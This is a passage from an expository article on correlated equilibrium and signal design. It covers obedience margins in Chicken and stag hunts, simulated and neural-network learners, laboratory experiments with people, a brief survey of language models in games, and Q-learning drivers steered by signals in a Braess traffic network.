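In Chicken, learners may not need such a head start. Suppose both drivers play the mixed equilibrium, Yielding with probability 2/3, and then start to obey Aumann's three-card rule in a small share $f$ of rounds. A driver who sees Dare knows that the other saw Yield. The other driver is now more likely than 2/3 to Yield, so Daring is better. A driver who sees Yield thinks that the other is equally likely to have seen Yield or Dare, so the chance that the other Yields is

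$$(1-f)\cdot\tfrac23+f\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23-\tfrac{f}{6}.$$

Yielding is then better by $f/2$, so even a slight tendency to obey gives the other driver a reason to obey. The drivers may still not learn to obey, because small departures from the mixed equilibrium can also push a fixed pair towards one always Daring and the other always Yielding.

Obedience must also survive mistakes. Consider again the rules that recommend Yield to both drivers with probability $\alpha$ and each one-sided combination with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. Suppose that the other driver, on seeing Dare, wrongly Yields with probability $d$. A driver who sees Yield gains 2 by obeying if the other Dares and loses 1 if the other Yields. On average, obeying gains

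$$\frac{-2\alpha+(1-\alpha)\left[2(1-d)-d\right]}{1+\alpha}=\frac{2-4\alpha-3d(1-\alpha)}{1+\alpha},$$

so Yielding remains optimal as long as

$$d\le\frac{2-4\alpha}{3(1-\alpha)}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Welfare if both obey | Margin after Yield | Largest tolerable $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 9 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 (three cards) | 10 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 10.2 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.45 | 10.35 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
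| 1/2 (best valid rule) | 10.5 | 0 | 0 |

As welfare rises, the rule tolerates fewer mistakes. At $\alpha=1/2$ it tolerates none of this kind, so the rule with the highest welfare in theory can be the hardest to learn.

Mistakes in the other direction are less disruptive but can persist. Suppose that under the best rule one driver sometimes Dares after seeing Yield, with probability $e$. The other driver then has more reason to Yield, but still does best by obeying as long as $e$ is at most 1/3. The first driver has no reason to stop, because both actions give the same expected payoff after Yield. Welfare falls to $10.5-3.75e$, and the obedient driver bears the whole loss. If $e$ is above 2/15 (about 13%), the three-card rule would have given higher welfare.

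A designer can avoid this by requiring a margin of at least $m$ for every recommendation. The obedience constraints become

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i})\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-m\right]\ge 0,$$

which are still linear, so the designer can find the best rule with the same kind of program as before. In Chicken, the best rule with margin $m$ has $\alpha=(2-m)/(4+m)$, for any $m$ up to 1. The margin costs

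$$\frac{9m}{2(4+m)}$$

in welfare. A margin of 0.1 costs about 0.11, and a margin of 0.5 costs 0.5, which gives the three-card rule.

### Simulated learners

In *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy simulated agents who do not know how the designer draws the recommendations. Each agent keeps 180 strategies, which are random at first. A strategy consists of a probability of following the recommendation and two actions to use otherwise, one for odd-numbered rounds and one for even-numbered rounds. Every two rounds, the agent changes a few strategies at random and calculates what each strategy would have earned against the opponents' recent actions. Strategies that would have earned more tend to replace the others, and the agent is more likely to play them next.

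Arifovic and colleagues ran each setting 500 times, and chose the games and recommendations to match earlier experiments with people. In their version of Chicken, both drivers get 7 if both Yield and nothing if both Dare. If only one Dares, that driver gets 9 and the other gets 3. Welfare in the mixed equilibrium is 10.8. Twelve agents met in random pairs for 20 rounds. The table shows results for the last five rounds next to each rule's smallest obedience margin.

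| Rule | Welfare if obeyed | Smallest margin | Average probability of following | Share of actions that matched the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the pure equilibria | 12 | 2 | 0.83 | 91.8% |
| Three cards | 12.67 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 80.6% |
| One Dares 80% of the time, both Dare 20% | 9.6 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 81.4% |
| Both Yield 80% of the time, one Dares 20% | 13.6 | −1.44 | 0.42 | 66.2% |

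The last column is higher than the one before it because agents who do not follow a recommendation may still choose the recommended action by chance. Agents followed the coin toss most, and it has by far the largest margin. They followed the three-card rule and the low-welfare rule about equally, although the low-welfare rule left them worse off than the mixed equilibrium, so a rule can be fairly easy to learn and still be bad for the players. Only the last rule is invalid, and agents followed it less over time. In longer runs of 100 rounds, agents came to follow the three valid rules at very high rates and followed the invalid one even less.

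These agents had a head start because every strategy could follow recommendations from the beginning, and did so half the time on average. Arifovic and colleagues removed part of this advantage in another game, Battle of the Sexes. Two players get 9 and 3 if they coordinate on one option, 3 and 9 if they coordinate on the other, and nothing otherwise. The designer showed both players one of two symbols, @ or #, instead of naming an option, so each agent also had to learn which symbol stood for which option.

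In this model, randomly matched agents coordinated 97.6% of the time in the last ten of 60 rounds when the recommendations named options. When the recommendations were symbols with no built-in meaning, agents coordinated only 73.5% of the time, and their average probability of following them fell to 0.30 by the last quarter of the game. Agents with no signals did better than those with symbols, coordinating 98.0% of the time. They could settle on one option, or use the round number as a shared signal by choosing one option in odd rounds and the other in even rounds.

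Neural networks can ignore signals even more completely. In a student paper, *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, Sampat (2026) trained two networks on a stream of coordination games. Each network saw the payoffs and its own private recommendation, and adjusted its play to reduce ordinary regret. Both learned to choose the same action whatever the recommendation was. Sampat tried enlarging the part of the input that carried the recommendation, and redesigning the networks so that they had to combine it with the payoffs, but with either change the networks followed the signals in 0% of test games. The rate rose to 43% when training began with games in which following the signals gave both players more than any Nash equilibrium.

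Even strong early training can wear off when the games change. In a separate experiment, Sampat trained networks on about two million stag hunts, and they then chose Stag in 99.5% of test games. When training switched to random games, that share soon fell to zero.

Sampat then replaced ordinary regret with *obedience regret*, the most that a player could gain by departing from the recommended action after each signal. The networks now followed the signals in 79% of new games on average, ranging from 68% to 90% across 100 checks. A game counted as a success if each network's most likely action matched each recommendation and its play differed between signals, so the networks could still disobey fairly often in a successful game.

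Another problem is that the training target, obedience regret, can be zero even if a player disobeys. In the paper's formula, a player's regret depends on the other network's behaviour but not on the player's own, so it measures only whether obeying would be in the player's interest. Regret had already fallen to zero at the first check, after 9,000 of 900,000 training steps, yet about a fifth of the test games still failed. The method also requires control over what the learners try to minimize, which a designer who only sends signals does not have.

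### Signals that remove the bad equilibrium

The signals so far carried no information about payoffs. If signals carry information about a hidden state, ignoring them can lower a player's payoff, and a designer may be able to use this to eliminate the bad equilibrium.

Suppose that on a tenth of days the stags are weak enough for one hunter to catch alone, so hunting Stag gives a payoff of 1 whatever the other hunter does. On other days the usual stag hunt payoffs apply, and only the designer knows which kind of day it is. Without signals, a hunter who hunts Stag alone has an expected payoff of 0.1, compared with 0.6 from Hare, so both hunting Hare every day remains an equilibrium.

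A public announcement can rule out Hare only if it makes hunting Stag alone worthwhile. After the announcement, the probability of weak stags must therefore be above 0.6. By Bayes plausibility, the designer can make such an announcement on at most 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, of days.

Private signals can do better. On half of the weak-stag days, the designer gives both hunters the number 1. On the other half of those days, and on a third of the ordinary days, the designer draws $m=0,1,2,\dots$ with probability $0.2\times0.8^m$ and tosses a coin to decide which hunter gets $m+1$ and which gets $m+2$. On all other days, both hunters get a blank card.

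A hunter who gets 1 calculates that the stags are weak with probability 0.055/0.085, or about 0.65. Hunting Stag therefore pays more than 0.6 on average, even if the other hunter never does. A hunter who gets 2 knows that the other has 1, with probability 5/9, or 3, with probability 4/9. The stags are weak with probability 1/7. Since a hunter with 1 hunts Stag, a hunter with 2 can expect at least

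$$\tfrac17+\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac59\approx0.62$$

from Stag, even if a hunter with 3 would hunt Hare. So a hunter with 2 also hunts Stag. The same calculation then applies to 3, 4 and every higher number. Both hunters must therefore hunt Stag on 40% of days. Even if they hunt Hare on all the others, welfare is 1.52, compared with 1.2 without signals and about 1.33 with the best public announcement that rules out Hare.

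*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) works out in general what such signals can achieve. In these games, each player chooses between a low action and a high action, such as Hare and Stag, and the high action becomes more attractive as more players choose it. The designer assumes the players will end up in the equilibrium where the high action is played least. In the paper's condition, *sequential obedience*, the designer puts some or all of the players in an imaginary random queue and tells them to choose the high action, without telling them their places. Each player in the queue must strictly prefer to comply even if only those earlier in it do.

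Let $\nu(\gamma,\theta)$ be the probability of queue $\gamma$ and state $\theta$, and let $d_i$ be player $i$'s gain from choosing the high action instead of the low one, given who else chooses it. Sequential obedience requires

$$\sum_{\gamma\ni i,\;\theta}\nu(\gamma,\theta)\,d_i\big(\text{players before } i \text{ in } \gamma,\;\theta\big)>0$$

for every player who is ever in the queue. Morris and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary, together with ordinary obedience. The two conditions are also sufficient if there is a state in which the high action is best for everyone whatever the others do, and all players sometimes choose it in that state.

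On an ordinary day, the first hunter in the queue loses 0.6 by hunting Stag and the second gains 0.4. A hunter equally likely to be first or second therefore loses 0.1 on average. On a weak-stag day, each gains 0.4. To guarantee Stag on all weak-stag days and on ordinary days that make up a share $x$ of all days, the designer needs $0.1\times0.4-0.1x>0$, so $x$ must be below 0.4. Private signals can thus guarantee Stag on almost half of all days.

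This guarantee can force the designer to accept a much worse outcome than under ordinary obedience. In an example from Morris and colleagues, two investors have costs of 7 and 8. Investing brings a return of 3 if the other also invests, and another 9 if the state is good, which happens half the time. The designer wants as much investment as possible. Under ordinary obedience, the designer does best by always telling the first investor to invest, and telling the second to invest whenever the state is good and 80% of the time when it is bad. If both obey, an average of 1.9 people invest. But neither investing is also an equilibrium, because each would lose money by investing alone.

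If the designer needs investment to be the only equilibrium, the average falls to just under 1.5. Both people then invest whenever the state is good and almost half the time when it is bad. The queue that achieves this puts the investor with the lower cost first twice as often as the other. With a public announcement, the designer can guarantee an average of only about 1.29.

This example is an uneven version of one in *On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva. They also computed the best signals for a designer who expects the worst equilibrium. In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) study public announcements to people who already have private information. They find that the best announcement for a designer who expects the worst equilibrium removes any uncertainty about what the others will do.

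In some games, news about the state cannot remove a bad equilibrium. If stags were never weak, no hunter would have a reason to hunt Stag alone, so the chain of reasoning could not start. If they were weak on only 1% of days, the designer could guarantee Stag on at most 5% of days. Kajii and Morris proved a general version of this limit in 1997. If the payoffs are almost always those of one fixed two-player, two-action game, some equilibrium has the players choosing that game's risk-dominant actions most of the time, whatever signals they get. In the stag hunt, the risk-dominant action is Hare. If Hare's payoff were 0.4 instead of 0.6, Stag would be risk-dominant, and the designer could guarantee Stag every day even if weak stags were extremely rare.

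### Does the guarantee hold for learners?

These results assume that players can reason through any number of steps. Learners may reach the same equilibrium through experience. Morris and colleagues note that if everyone starts with the low action and players keep switching to best replies, play ends in the equilibrium where the high action is played least. With the numbered cards, both hunters hunt Stag after every number in that equilibrium. Hunters who start with Hare would therefore switch to Stag first on seeing 1, then on seeing 2, and so on.

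The guarantee also holds for any hunters whose per-signal regret vanishes. When a hunter sees 1, hunting Hare earns about 0.05 less on average than hunting Stag, whatever the other hunter does. If regret for this signal vanishes, so does the share of these rounds in which the hunter chooses Hare. A hunter who sees 2 then almost always faces either a hunter who saw 1 and hunts Stag or a hunter who saw 3, so hunting Hare earns about 0.02 less on average and must also become rare. The same argument works for each higher number in turn.

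It is not enough for ordinary regret to vanish, because it is also zero if both hunters ignore the cards and always hunt Hare.

Keeping regret low for each signal takes longer because the learner sees each one less often. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that when learners run a separate copy of a standard algorithm for each of two public signals, the bound on total regret grows by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. By the same argument, $S$ signals give a factor of about $\sqrt S$.

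Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that information alone cannot always steer such learners to the designer's target. In their game, two players decide whether to invest, and the designer wants both to invest in every round. If investing is best for each player in every state, the learners learn to do so without help. But if investing together loses money on average, no public signal can make both invest every time. The players' beliefs must average to the prior, so at least one signal leaves them expecting a loss. Fully rational players would also refuse to invest after that signal, so this limit does not come from learning.

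Learning can greatly increase the time the numbered cards take to work. Suppose hunters compare the average payoffs Stag and Hare would have earned in all past rounds when they saw the same number. Until hunters with 1 have switched to Stag, hunting Stag on seeing 2 is worth only 1/7, the chance that the stags are weak. Afterwards it is worth about 0.62, barely more than the 0.6 from Hare. Stag's average therefore exceeds Hare's only once the later rounds make up at least 96% of the record, so hunters with 2 take about 25 times as long to switch as hunters with 1. Each further number takes 25 times as long again. If hunters with 1 switch after 100 rounds, hunters with 4 switch after more than 1.5 million. Hunters who give less weight to old rounds can adjust faster, but an advantage of 0.02 is still hard to detect when payoffs vary so much.

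The designer can speed this up by using the numbered cards on only a ninth of ordinary days instead of a third. Hunting Stag is then worth about 0.70 to a hunter whose partner hunts Stag only with a lower number, and each new number takes about 3.6 times as long as the one before, rather than 25 times. But the hunters now hunt Stag on only 20% of days, not much more than the one sixth that a public announcement can guarantee, and welfare falls from 1.52 to 1.36.

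## Do people follow random recommendations?

People have an advantage over simulated learners because they know what a recommendation is for and can guess that the other player has received one too. In laboratory games, they usually follow valid random recommendations more often than chance, but rarely every time. How often they do so depends on the signalling rule and on what they expect the other player to do.

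### Recommending a fixed equilibrium

The earliest experiments did not use random signals. In *Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992), an arbiter publicly assigned an equilibrium to two players, who were free to ignore it. Each player had a reason to comply if the other did, but that reason was not enough when another equilibrium paid both players more, or when the assignment treated players in equal positions unequally. Brandts and MacLeod (1995) also tested public, non-binding recommendations without a random draw.

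*Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* was a follow-up study that used a game like the stag hunt. Most subjects failed to reach the better equilibrium without an assignment, but most reached it every time with one. No-regret learners could keep playing Hare whatever the designer announced, but people seem to take an announcement of Stag as a reason to expect each other to play Stag.

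### Private recommendations in Chicken

In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) privately recommended actions to people playing a version of Chicken. Each driver gets 39 if both Yield and 3 if both Dare. If only one Dares, that driver gets 48 and the other gets 9. The rule recommended Yield to both with probability 0.25, and each of the two combinations with a single Dare with probability 0.375. By Forges and Ray's formula, this is the best valid rule. It gives the two drivers an expected total of 62.25, compared with 57 for a coin toss between the pure equilibria. According to Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, people followed about 80% of these recommendations. They earned well above the mixed equilibrium payoff, but less than if everyone had obeyed.

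Because this rule was valid and also raised payoffs, either property could explain why people followed it. Duffy and Feltovich separated the two properties by comparing the four rules that Arifovic and colleagues later used in their simulations. The game was the same version of Chicken, in which players get 7 each if both Yield and nothing if both Dare. If only one Dares, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. The experiment had 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates, in 16 sessions of 12. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. Duffy and Feltovich announced the probabilities and told subjects they did not have to follow the recommendations.

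| Rule | Followed Yield | Followed Dare | Followed overall | Match expected in the mixed equilibrium | Welfare if all obeyed | Actual welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the pure equilibria | 77.7% | 56.7% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 12 | 11.30 |
| Three cards | 73.2% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 53.1% | 12.67 | 10.89 |
| One Dares 80% of the time, both Dare 20% | 63.1% | 47.7% | 54.1% | 48.3% | 9.6 | 10.35 |
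| Both Yield 80% of the time, one Dares 20% | 60.8% | 51.1% | 59.9% | 58.0% | 13.6 | 10.70 |
| No recommendations | – | – | – | – | – | 10.77 |

The last rule is invalid. It would give the highest welfare if everyone obeyed it, but people followed it barely more often than chance, and the rate fell to 50.8% in the last five rounds. They were therefore not simply trying to please the experimenters or following any recommendation that would give a high joint payoff.

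The low-welfare rule in the third row is valid, and the simulated learners followed it about as often as they followed the three cards. But in the last five rounds, people followed the three cards 76.2% of the time and the low-welfare rule only 52.9%. This suggests that people want a rule to make them better off, not just to be safe to obey. Duffy and Feltovich also mention another explanation, suggested by a referee. Under the two rules that people followed most, the chance that the other player was told to Yield is always 0, ½ or 1. The other two rules involve thirds or ninths, which people may have found harder to work with.

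Drivers' expectations about whether others will obey can also be self-fulfilling. Daring pays more than Yielding only if the other driver Yields more than 60% of the time. At the rates in the table, a driver told to Yield under the three-card rule faced an opponent who Yielded about 50% of the time, and a driver told to Dare faced one who Yielded 73% of the time. Obeying was therefore better in both cases, even though drivers ignored a quarter of recommendations. Under the low-welfare rule, a driver told to Dare faced an opponent who Yielded 59.5% of the time, so obeying no longer brought any gain. Under the invalid rule, a driver told to Yield would have gained 1.44 by Daring if others had obeyed, but so many disobeyed that this gain vanished too.

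### Opponents who always obey

Subjects might disobey recommendations because they distrust the other player, misunderstand the game, or dislike unequal payoffs. Cason and Sharma tested these explanations by having some subjects play against computer programs that always followed the recommendations they received. These subjects played the recommended equilibrium. Subjects who misunderstood what a recommendation implied should have had similar trouble against a program, so the change in behavior suggests that distrust caused the disobedience.

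Playing with robots also removed a reason to resent the recommendations, because no other person earned 48 while the subject earned 9. Cason and Sharma therefore added a treatment in which other people received the robots' earnings. Subjects still played the equilibrium, and Cason and Sharma conclude that uncertainty about what others expect, rather than concern about others' payoffs, explains the disobedience. Duffy and Feltovich interpret the results as showing that distrust, concern about others' payoffs and errors all had some effect.

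Distrust is especially damaging to this rule because a driver told to Yield expects 21 from either action when the other driver obeys. If the other driver might Yield after being told to Dare, Daring becomes the better choice. Playing with a robot removes that doubt, but the two actions still earn the same on average, so average earnings alone cannot explain why people obeyed when playing with robots. They may have preferred the smaller risk, because Yielding pays 9 or 39, while Daring pays 3 or 48.

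### Learning what a signal means

In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) used public signals in the Battle of the Sexes game that Arifovic and colleagues later simulated, with the two options labelled X and Y. Before each of 60 rounds, a computer announced X or Y to both players with equal probability, or one of the symbols @ and #, or nothing. The players were 214 students at a university in Hong Kong, who either played with a random member of their group each round or kept the same partner throughout. The instructions avoided the word "recommendation" and did not suggest using the announcements.

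| Partners | Announcement | Coordinated, all rounds | Coordinated, last ten rounds | Coordinated by following the announcement, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | X or Y | 91.1% | 99.3% | 90.7% |
| Changing | @ or # | 58.0% | 67.4% | 31.6% |
| Changing | None | 54.8% | 59.6% | – |
| Fixed | X or Y | 85.7% | 87.8% | 70.9% |
| Fixed | @ or # | 91.5% | 100% | 67.1% |
| Fixed | None | 86.9% | 80.0% | – |

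Welfare is 12 in a round where the players coordinate and 0 otherwise. With changing partners, announcements that named an option raised average welfare from 6.6 to 10.9. Symbols raised it only to 7.0, which was not a statistically significant gain. By the revelation principle, both kinds of signal support the same equilibrium, but people first have to agree on what a symbol means. Five of the nine groups with changing partners did, three taking @ to mean X and two taking it to mean Y.

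People with a fixed partner did well without any signal. Most pairs who saw no announcement took turns, usually switching between X and Y every round. Among pairs who did see announcements, two of the eight with symbols took turns instead of following them, and two of the nine with named options spent long stretches on one option whatever the computer announced. A designer's signals therefore help most when players are strangers, because they have no shared history to coordinate on.

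In simulations by Arifovic and colleagues, learners coordinated almost as well as people who heard the options named. Without signals, the simulated learners did just as well, but people with changing partners coordinated only 59.6% of the time in the last ten rounds. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how much people need a signal.

### Public and private signals

In theory, the private three-card rule in Duffy and Feltovich's game yields welfare of 12.67, and the coin toss, which is effectively public, yields 12. In practice, the three-card rule yielded 10.89 and the coin toss 11.30. None of the differences in payoffs between the four rules was statistically significant.

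Partial obedience can use up the whole advantage. Suppose both drivers follow every recommendation with probability $r$, independently of each other. The expected welfare of the three-card rule is then

$$\frac{24+4r+10r^2}{3},$$

which exceeds the 10.8 of the mixed equilibrium only if $r$ is above about 0.74. People followed 73.3% of these recommendations, so it is not surprising that they earned little more than they did without any.

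In Battle of the Sexes, strangers coordinated on the announced option in 90.7% of rounds, but in Chicken both players followed the coin toss in only 45.4%. Public announcements alone can't account for this gap, because the games also differ. A player who ignores the announcement in Battle of the Sexes gets nothing if the other player follows it. In Chicken, a driver told to Dare can Yield instead and still get 7, and people followed Dare much less often than Yield. Bone and colleagues (2013) used a public device in both games, and people more often followed it and coordinated in a symmetric Battle of the Sexes than in Chicken, which suggests that the game itself matters even when the signal is delivered the same way.

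### Correlation without a designer

Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, tested whether people can reach a correlated equilibrium without outside signals, as Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem predicts for players who respond to regret. Pairs of players met repeatedly. In most treatments they did not know each other's payoffs, but they saw either what each of their own actions had earned on average or would have earned.

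One of the games resembles rock-paper-scissors. If the players' choices match, both get nothing. Otherwise one gets 200 and the other 100, depending on the combination. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses at random, their choices match a third of the time, and average welfare is 200. In a better correlated equilibrium, their choices never match, the other six combinations occur equally often, and welfare is 300. Average play came close to this better equilibrium.

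The results for Chicken were more varied. When players saw what the other action would have earned and knew little about their partner, average play was close to the pure equilibria. In some other treatments, many pairs settled on both Yielding, which is better for the pair but not an equilibrium of a single round. People who learn from experience can therefore settle on different outcomes depending on what they see, which leaves room for a designer to influence the outcome.

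Friedman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Georgalos and colleagues (2020), which used a game with a pure Nash equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium that pays everyone more. To reach the better outcome, players had to commit to a random device's recommendation before seeing it. In the main treatments, only a small and declining share did so, and play approached the Nash equilibrium.

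### Route recommendations with a hidden state

The signals in these experiments carried no information about payoffs, but those in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) did. Each participant received a private recommendation to take one of three routes, based on traffic conditions they could not observe. The signalling rule was the best valid one, and if everyone obeyed, total travel cost would be about 13% lower than in equilibrium without recommendations. The analysis covers 33 students, who took part one at a time for 100 rounds each while a computer simulated the other drivers. Participants also saw a rating of the recommendations, out of five stars, based on earlier reviews. After each round they saw the travel times on all three routes and added their own review.

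Participants followed about 87% of recommendations, and the rating rose from 2.5 to 4.67 by the end of the last participant's session. But the experiment's design encouraged obedience. Participants were told to follow recommendations with a likelihood proportional to the rating, and the review slider started at five stars. Most participants gave five stars in at least half of their rounds. They also received a bonus of up to \$10 for choosing routes as earlier participants had, and nothing for short travel times. High ratings could therefore lead participants to obey, and their obedience could lead later participants to do the same, even if the recommendations were of little use.

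Zhu and Savla also tested whether regret drives obedience. They measured regret as the extra travel time on the recommended route compared with the fastest route. Across all 3,300 rounds, they found no good fit between average regret and the rating. After dropping the early ratings and the roughly half of the data with low average regret, they found a moderate relationship, with regret accounting for about 62% of the variation in ratings. This is weak support for the theory because they chose these cut-offs after seeing the data.

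### Language models

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested another kind of signal on language models by telling them how similar the other player was to them. In its version of Chicken, most models started near the mixed equilibrium, Yielding 90% of the time. Most similarity scores made them Yield more often, usually every time, even though a model whose opponent always Yields would gain by Daring. Within 20 rounds, people had stopped following a rule with the same weakness. However, a similarity score, unlike a random draw, is also evidence about what the other model will do. There were exceptions to the increase in Yielding, such as the model Gemma, which never Yielded when told that the similarity was 0%.

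The mediator in *CoopEval* (2026) plays on behalf of the models that delegate to it, so they can't disobey it afterwards as they could a recommendation. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) has models play a repeated stag hunt in which they read public reports, some of which are corrupted, of one another's choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests models in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes without communication or history, which provides a baseline for measuring what a shared random signal would add.

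### What raises obedience

The robot treatment is the best evidence for a single cause, because it changed what people could expect from the other player and kept the recommendations the same. A designer could aim for the same effect by choosing a rule with a comfortable margin. Naming actions plainly and treating players alike also help. Anbarcı and colleagues (2018) found that people in Battle of the Sexes followed recommendations more often when the two players' payoffs were more equal.

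Experience had a surprisingly small effect on whether Duffy and Feltovich's subjects followed recommendations. They were somewhat more likely to follow them if doing so had worked well before. But they kept to the same strategy of following or not following 64.6% of the time after a choice that turned out to be right, and 60.6% of the time after a wrong one. Twenty rounds may be too few for regret to shape behaviour much, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave after thousands of rounds.

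The samples are also narrow. Most subjects were students playing for about \$15 to \$20, and most games had two players and two actions. Duffy and Feltovich ran only four sessions for each rule. All four would go in the predicted direction by chance one time in 16, so their session-level comparisons with the mixed equilibrium could not produce stronger evidence than that. In both experiments Duffy worked on, the experimenters announced the true probabilities, quizzed subjects on the instructions and had no stake in the outcome. Drivers would have more reason to distrust a navigation company that keeps its rule secret and earns money from certain routes.

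## Can signals lead learners to an outcome that is not an equilibrium?

Most of the targets so far have been equilibria, because players who reach one have no reason to leave. But some learners can fail to notice that they have a reason to leave an outcome. If they learn about an action only by trying it, and rarely try it, their estimate of it can stay wrong for a long time. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, use signals to exploit this. In their simulations, a designer keeps hundreds of drivers close to the best traffic pattern, although almost any of them could save time by leaving it.

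### The Braess network

The drivers all make the same trip, and each chooses one of three routes. Up starts on a narrow road, where the travel time equals the share of drivers on it, and ends on a wide road that always takes 1. Down starts on a wide road and ends on a narrow one. Cross uses both narrow roads, with an instant link between them. If $n_u$, $n_d$ and $n_c$ of the $N$ drivers choose each route, the travel times are

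$$t_u=1+\frac{n_u+n_c}{N},\qquad t_d=1+\frac{n_d+n_c}{N},\qquad t_c=1+\frac{n_c}{N}.$$

If everyone crosses, the trip takes 2. This is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches to Up or Down still needs 2. If half the drivers go Up and half go Down, the trip takes 1.5, but with 100 drivers, anyone who switched to Cross would need 1.01. The even split therefore has an obedience margin of −0.49 for every driver. Dietrich Braess described this kind of network in 1968 to show that a new road can slow traffic, since without the link the even split would be an equilibrium.

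With very many drivers, every correlated equilibrium has the same travel times as the ordinary equilibrium, so no valid signalling rule helps much here. A designer can get the even split only if drivers misjudge the link.

### How a signal selects a belief

*Q-learning* is a simple and widely used form of learning by trial and error. In this model, each driver keeps a table of estimated payoffs, with a row for each signal and a column for each route. On seeing a signal, the driver looks only at that row. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the driver takes the route that looks best there, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the driver explores by picking a route at random. If the driver saw signal $s$, took route $a$ and received payoff $r$, one entry changes:

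$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is minus the travel time, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the best estimate for the next signal, $s'$. In the main experiment, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0$, so the new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest result.

Suppose one of 100 drivers has these estimates, written as travel times, so that lower is better.

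| Signal | Up | Down | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Blue | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.65 |

If the designer shows blue, the driver goes Up. If the drivers split evenly in that round, the trip takes 1.5 and the estimate for Up falls to 0.9 × 1.55 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.545. The estimate for Cross stays at 1.65, although crossing would have taken 1.01.

If the designer shows red, the driver crosses. The designer can show red in rounds when 80 drivers cross and the trip takes 1.8. The first such trip raises the driver's estimate for Cross from 1.60 to 1.62. After seven, the estimate passes 1.70, and the driver starts going Up on red as well. Yet Cross was the fastest route in all seven rounds, because Up and Down took 1.9 with 10 drivers on each. The driver switched because he compared crossing in heavy traffic with going Up in lighter traffic.

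A designer who can see the table thus chooses both what the driver does now and which estimate the driver revises. If several signals would send the driver Up, the one with the most pessimistic estimate for Up raises that estimate the most. If every signal would make the driver cross, the one with the most optimistic estimate for Cross lowers that estimate the most. Carissimo and colleagues used this idea to build an algorithm that fills Up and Down as evenly as it can and gives the remaining drivers signals that make crossing look worse.

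Drivers can make this kind of mistake without a designer. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 Q-learners on the same network for 100,000 rounds without signals. Traffic often moved in cycles. When nearly everyone crossed, the estimates for crossing got worse until many drivers switched to Up and Down at about the same time. Travel times dropped suddenly, then rose gradually as drivers rediscovered the link. Average travel times were shorter than in equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a similar cycle in a prisoner's dilemma, where learners that have been defecting still have the estimate for cooperating that they formed when both cooperated.

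### Why the signals must vary, and why more of them help

To steer Q-learners, the designer has to keep changing the signals they see, because a signal that never changes has no effect of its own. A driver who always sees red uses and updates only the red row of the Q-table, and so learns exactly as if there were no signals and that row were the whole table. This is true even if different drivers see different colours.

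Carissimo and colleagues prove two theorems about what the designer can make a driver do at a given moment, ignoring exploration. The first is that adding a signal never shrinks the set of routes the designer can trigger. The old rows are still there, and the new one may favour another route. The second theorem assumes that each new row has some positive probability $p$ of favouring a given route. With $m$ such rows drawn independently, the chance that none of them favours it is

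$$(1-p)^m,$$

which goes to zero as $m$ grows. If only 5% of rows favour Up, for example, the designer has no way to send a particular driver Up in 86% of cases with 3 signals, but in less than 1% of cases with 93.

These theorems are fairly weak and describe a table only at one moment. They don't show that a row which favours Up today will still favour it after the driver has used it, or that the designer can find a good combination of signals for all the drivers. With 100 drivers and 3 signals there are $3^{100}$ combinations, so the algorithm relies on rules of thumb. The evidence that signals can hold drivers near the even split comes from the simulations.

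### The experiment

Carissimo and colleagues varied the number of drivers from 100 to 900 and the number of signals from 3 to 93. They ran each setting 40 times for 10,000 rounds, with exploration fading to zero, and compared their algorithm with random signals and with no signals. They put welfare on a scale from 0, where everyone crosses, to 1, where drivers split evenly.

| Signals | Result |
|---|---|
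| Chosen by the algorithm, 93 signals | Very close to the even split |
| Chosen by the algorithm, 3 signals | About as good as no signals, reached slightly faster |
| None | Better than equilibrium, but short of the even split |
| Random, 3 signals | Everyone crosses |

The algorithm did better with more signals, and the number of drivers made little difference. Random signals consistently gave the worst results. This may be because the helpful cycles depend on drivers changing routes at the same time, and random signals keep them from doing so. The successful signals here are very different from a traffic light or Aumann's cards, because the designer picks each one in response to what a particular driver currently believes rather than drawing it from a fixed table of probabilities.

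### What the designer needs

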